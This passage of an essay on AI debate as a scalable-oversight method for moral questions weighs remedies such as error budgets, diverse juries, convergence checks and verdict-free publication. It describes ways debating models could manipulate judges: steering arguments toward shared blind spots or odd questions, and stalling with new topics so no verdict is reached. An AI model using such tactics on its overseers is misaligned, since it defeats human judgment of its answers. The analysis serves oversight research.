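Giving each step more support doesn't protect the chain. Suppose three independent reasons support each of the ten steps, and a step holds if the judge accepts at least two of its reasons. The argument now depends on 30 answers. At an error rate of 10%, Bob may overwrite three of them, enough to defeat all three reasons for one step. If each step has more reasons, the number of answers Bob may overwrite grows in proportion. At that error rate, a chain whose steps all have equal support can safely have only about five steps, however many reasons support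 each one. At 1%, it can have about 50.

These examples count errors among the questions in the debate. The researchers point out that ε could instead refer to the questions people normally answer. Debaters might then steer towards strange questions that make up less than 10% of those, which would let Bob overwrite every answer in the debate. Counting only the debate's questions avoids this, but people's accuracy on ordinary questions may then be a poor guide to the right value of ε.

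A commenter objected that no experiment can verify ε when there are no known answers to compare with the judge's. A respondent offered two partial solutions. Sometimes a team of experts with more time can give more accurate answers, which would help estimate the error rate of ordinary judges. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the protocol stops making progress on useful tasks, and then lower it slightly. The respondent conceded that the second method sets ε by what is practical rather than what is safe.

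Both solutions work less well in ethics. A team of experts might notice that a judge had overlooked the waiting patients, but the experts might share the judge's intuition about Maria. Developers also can't easily tell when a protocol has stopped making progress on moral questions.

### Several judges with different mistakes

In a talk at Cambridge, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) proposed using juries to make it harder for debaters to steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots. Carro and colleagues report that a theoretical paper Voudouris wrote with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata makes a similar case for diverse juries, and stresses a jury's performance on the worst claims debaters can reach, not just its average performance.

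In the earlier example, a debater facing one judge could exploit the judge's mistakes on five of 100 claims. With three judges who vote, the debater needs a claim that at least two get wrong. If each judge errs independently on 5% of claims, there will be fewer than one such claim on average, but if all three make the same five mistakes, there will still be five.

A jury can still be misled even if its members make mistakes independently. If the debate could end on any of 10,000 claims, more than 70 would mislead a majority of the jurors, and a capable debater might find one.

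As with mock juries, a majority vote amplifies any lean that the judges share. If each judge has a 70% chance of favouring the wrong answer to a question, a panel of 25 will favour it 98% of the time. Voting averages out only the errors that differ between judges. Twelve English jurors in 1785 would probably have agreed that sex between men was a crime, but their agreement would have been poor evidence that they were right.

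Using models from different companies may not provide enough variety. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 confident errors by a judge model called Jev. On 82 of them, the median verdict of three models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek was the same wrong answer. Some of these may be mistakes in the answer key, which would also make the models seem to share errors, but on a moral question nobody could check whether the models were wrong.

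In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment, discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels of different AI models from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels made up of copies of one model fell slightly. The judges on the mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

On a moral question, someone also has to decide which differences between judges matter. A panel of Catholics, utilitarians and nurses may have fewer shared blind spots about the ventilator than a panel of philosophers. But if these groups would still disagree after hearing every argument, whoever chooses the panel largely decides the verdict by setting how many seats each group gets.

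### Debates without a winner

A debate doesn't have to end in a verdict. Irving and colleagues suggest recording the judge's opinion after every statement, which can show when a verdict would be misleading. Three hypothetical records of how likely a judge thinks it is that withdrawal is right can illustrate this.

| Record | Before the debate | After each of five statements |
|---|---|---|
| Still swinging | 35% | 60%, 38%, 59%, 39%, 58% |
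| Settling near even | 35% | 60%, 44%, 53%, 49%, 51% |
| Hardly moving | 20% | 21%, 20%, 21%, 20%, 20% |

In the first case, the winner depends on who speaks last. In the second, a forced choice would turn a near tie into a win. In the third, the judge's opinion is stable, but it was just as stable before anyone spoke, so the verdict would mostly repeat what the judge already believed. A check for convergence therefore needs to include the judge's opinion before the debate.

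A rule might withhold the verdict unless the last three statements each moved the judge by less than five percentage points. This would catch many debates that end too soon, but a judge can still settle on the wrong answer because of an intuition that neither debater challenged. A debater who expected to lose could also exploit the rule by continually introducing new topics so that the judge never settled. If an unsettled debate leaves Maria on the ventilator, this tactic helps only the debater arguing to keep her on it.

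Another way to withhold weak verdicts is to discard those in which the judge has low confidence. When Carro and colleagues kept only human judgments with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75%, but only 27.6% of the judgments remained. Their questions were factual. On moral questions, people can be very confident simply because one answer is intuitive, so the same filter might mainly keep verdicts for the position that is easier to argue.

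Developers could also publish the arguments without naming a winner. A hospital ethics committee might receive the best case for each policy, the unanswered objections and the points the debaters agreed on. The committee could then take more time than the judge had, consult patients and look for arguments that both debaters missed.

Publication leaves the committee members with their own intuitions, and they may remember Maria better than the review schedule. It also provides no reward for training unless developers can score the arguments without choosing a winner. It is therefore better suited to advising people than to teaching a model which moral answers to give.

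| Remedy | What it can reduce | What it leaves | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| More rounds and time | Premature endings, and arguments that are hard to find | Vividness and intuition | Very short debates did not help on reading questions |
| Simultaneous turns | The second speaker's advantage | Almost every other source of ease | One position still won most debates on moral questions |
| Rewording the question | An unequal burden of proof | Intuitions about the case itself | Indirect, from tournament motions |
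| Choosing positions | Assignments that nobody could defend well | The incentive to choose what the judge likes | Models often switched to suit the judge |
| Judging steps separately | The conclusion's influence on how judges see the premises | The penalty for long chains | Trials with people stopped some evasion but missed hidden flaws |
| Prover-estimator debate | The need to locate a hidden flaw | Biased final judgments, and the disadvantage of long chains | A proof under strict conditions, and a failed test on small models |
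| Overwriting answers | Wins that depend on a few mistakes | Widespread bias, and a heavier burden on long chains | Theory only |
| Diverse panels | Mistakes that few judges share | Mistakes that most judges share | Gains on factual questions |
| Checking whether opinions settle | Verdicts that depend on when the debate stops | A stable but mistaken opinion | Proposed, but not tested on moral debates |
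| Publishing without a verdict | Pressure to choose a winner too soon | Readers' own intuitions | No direct test |
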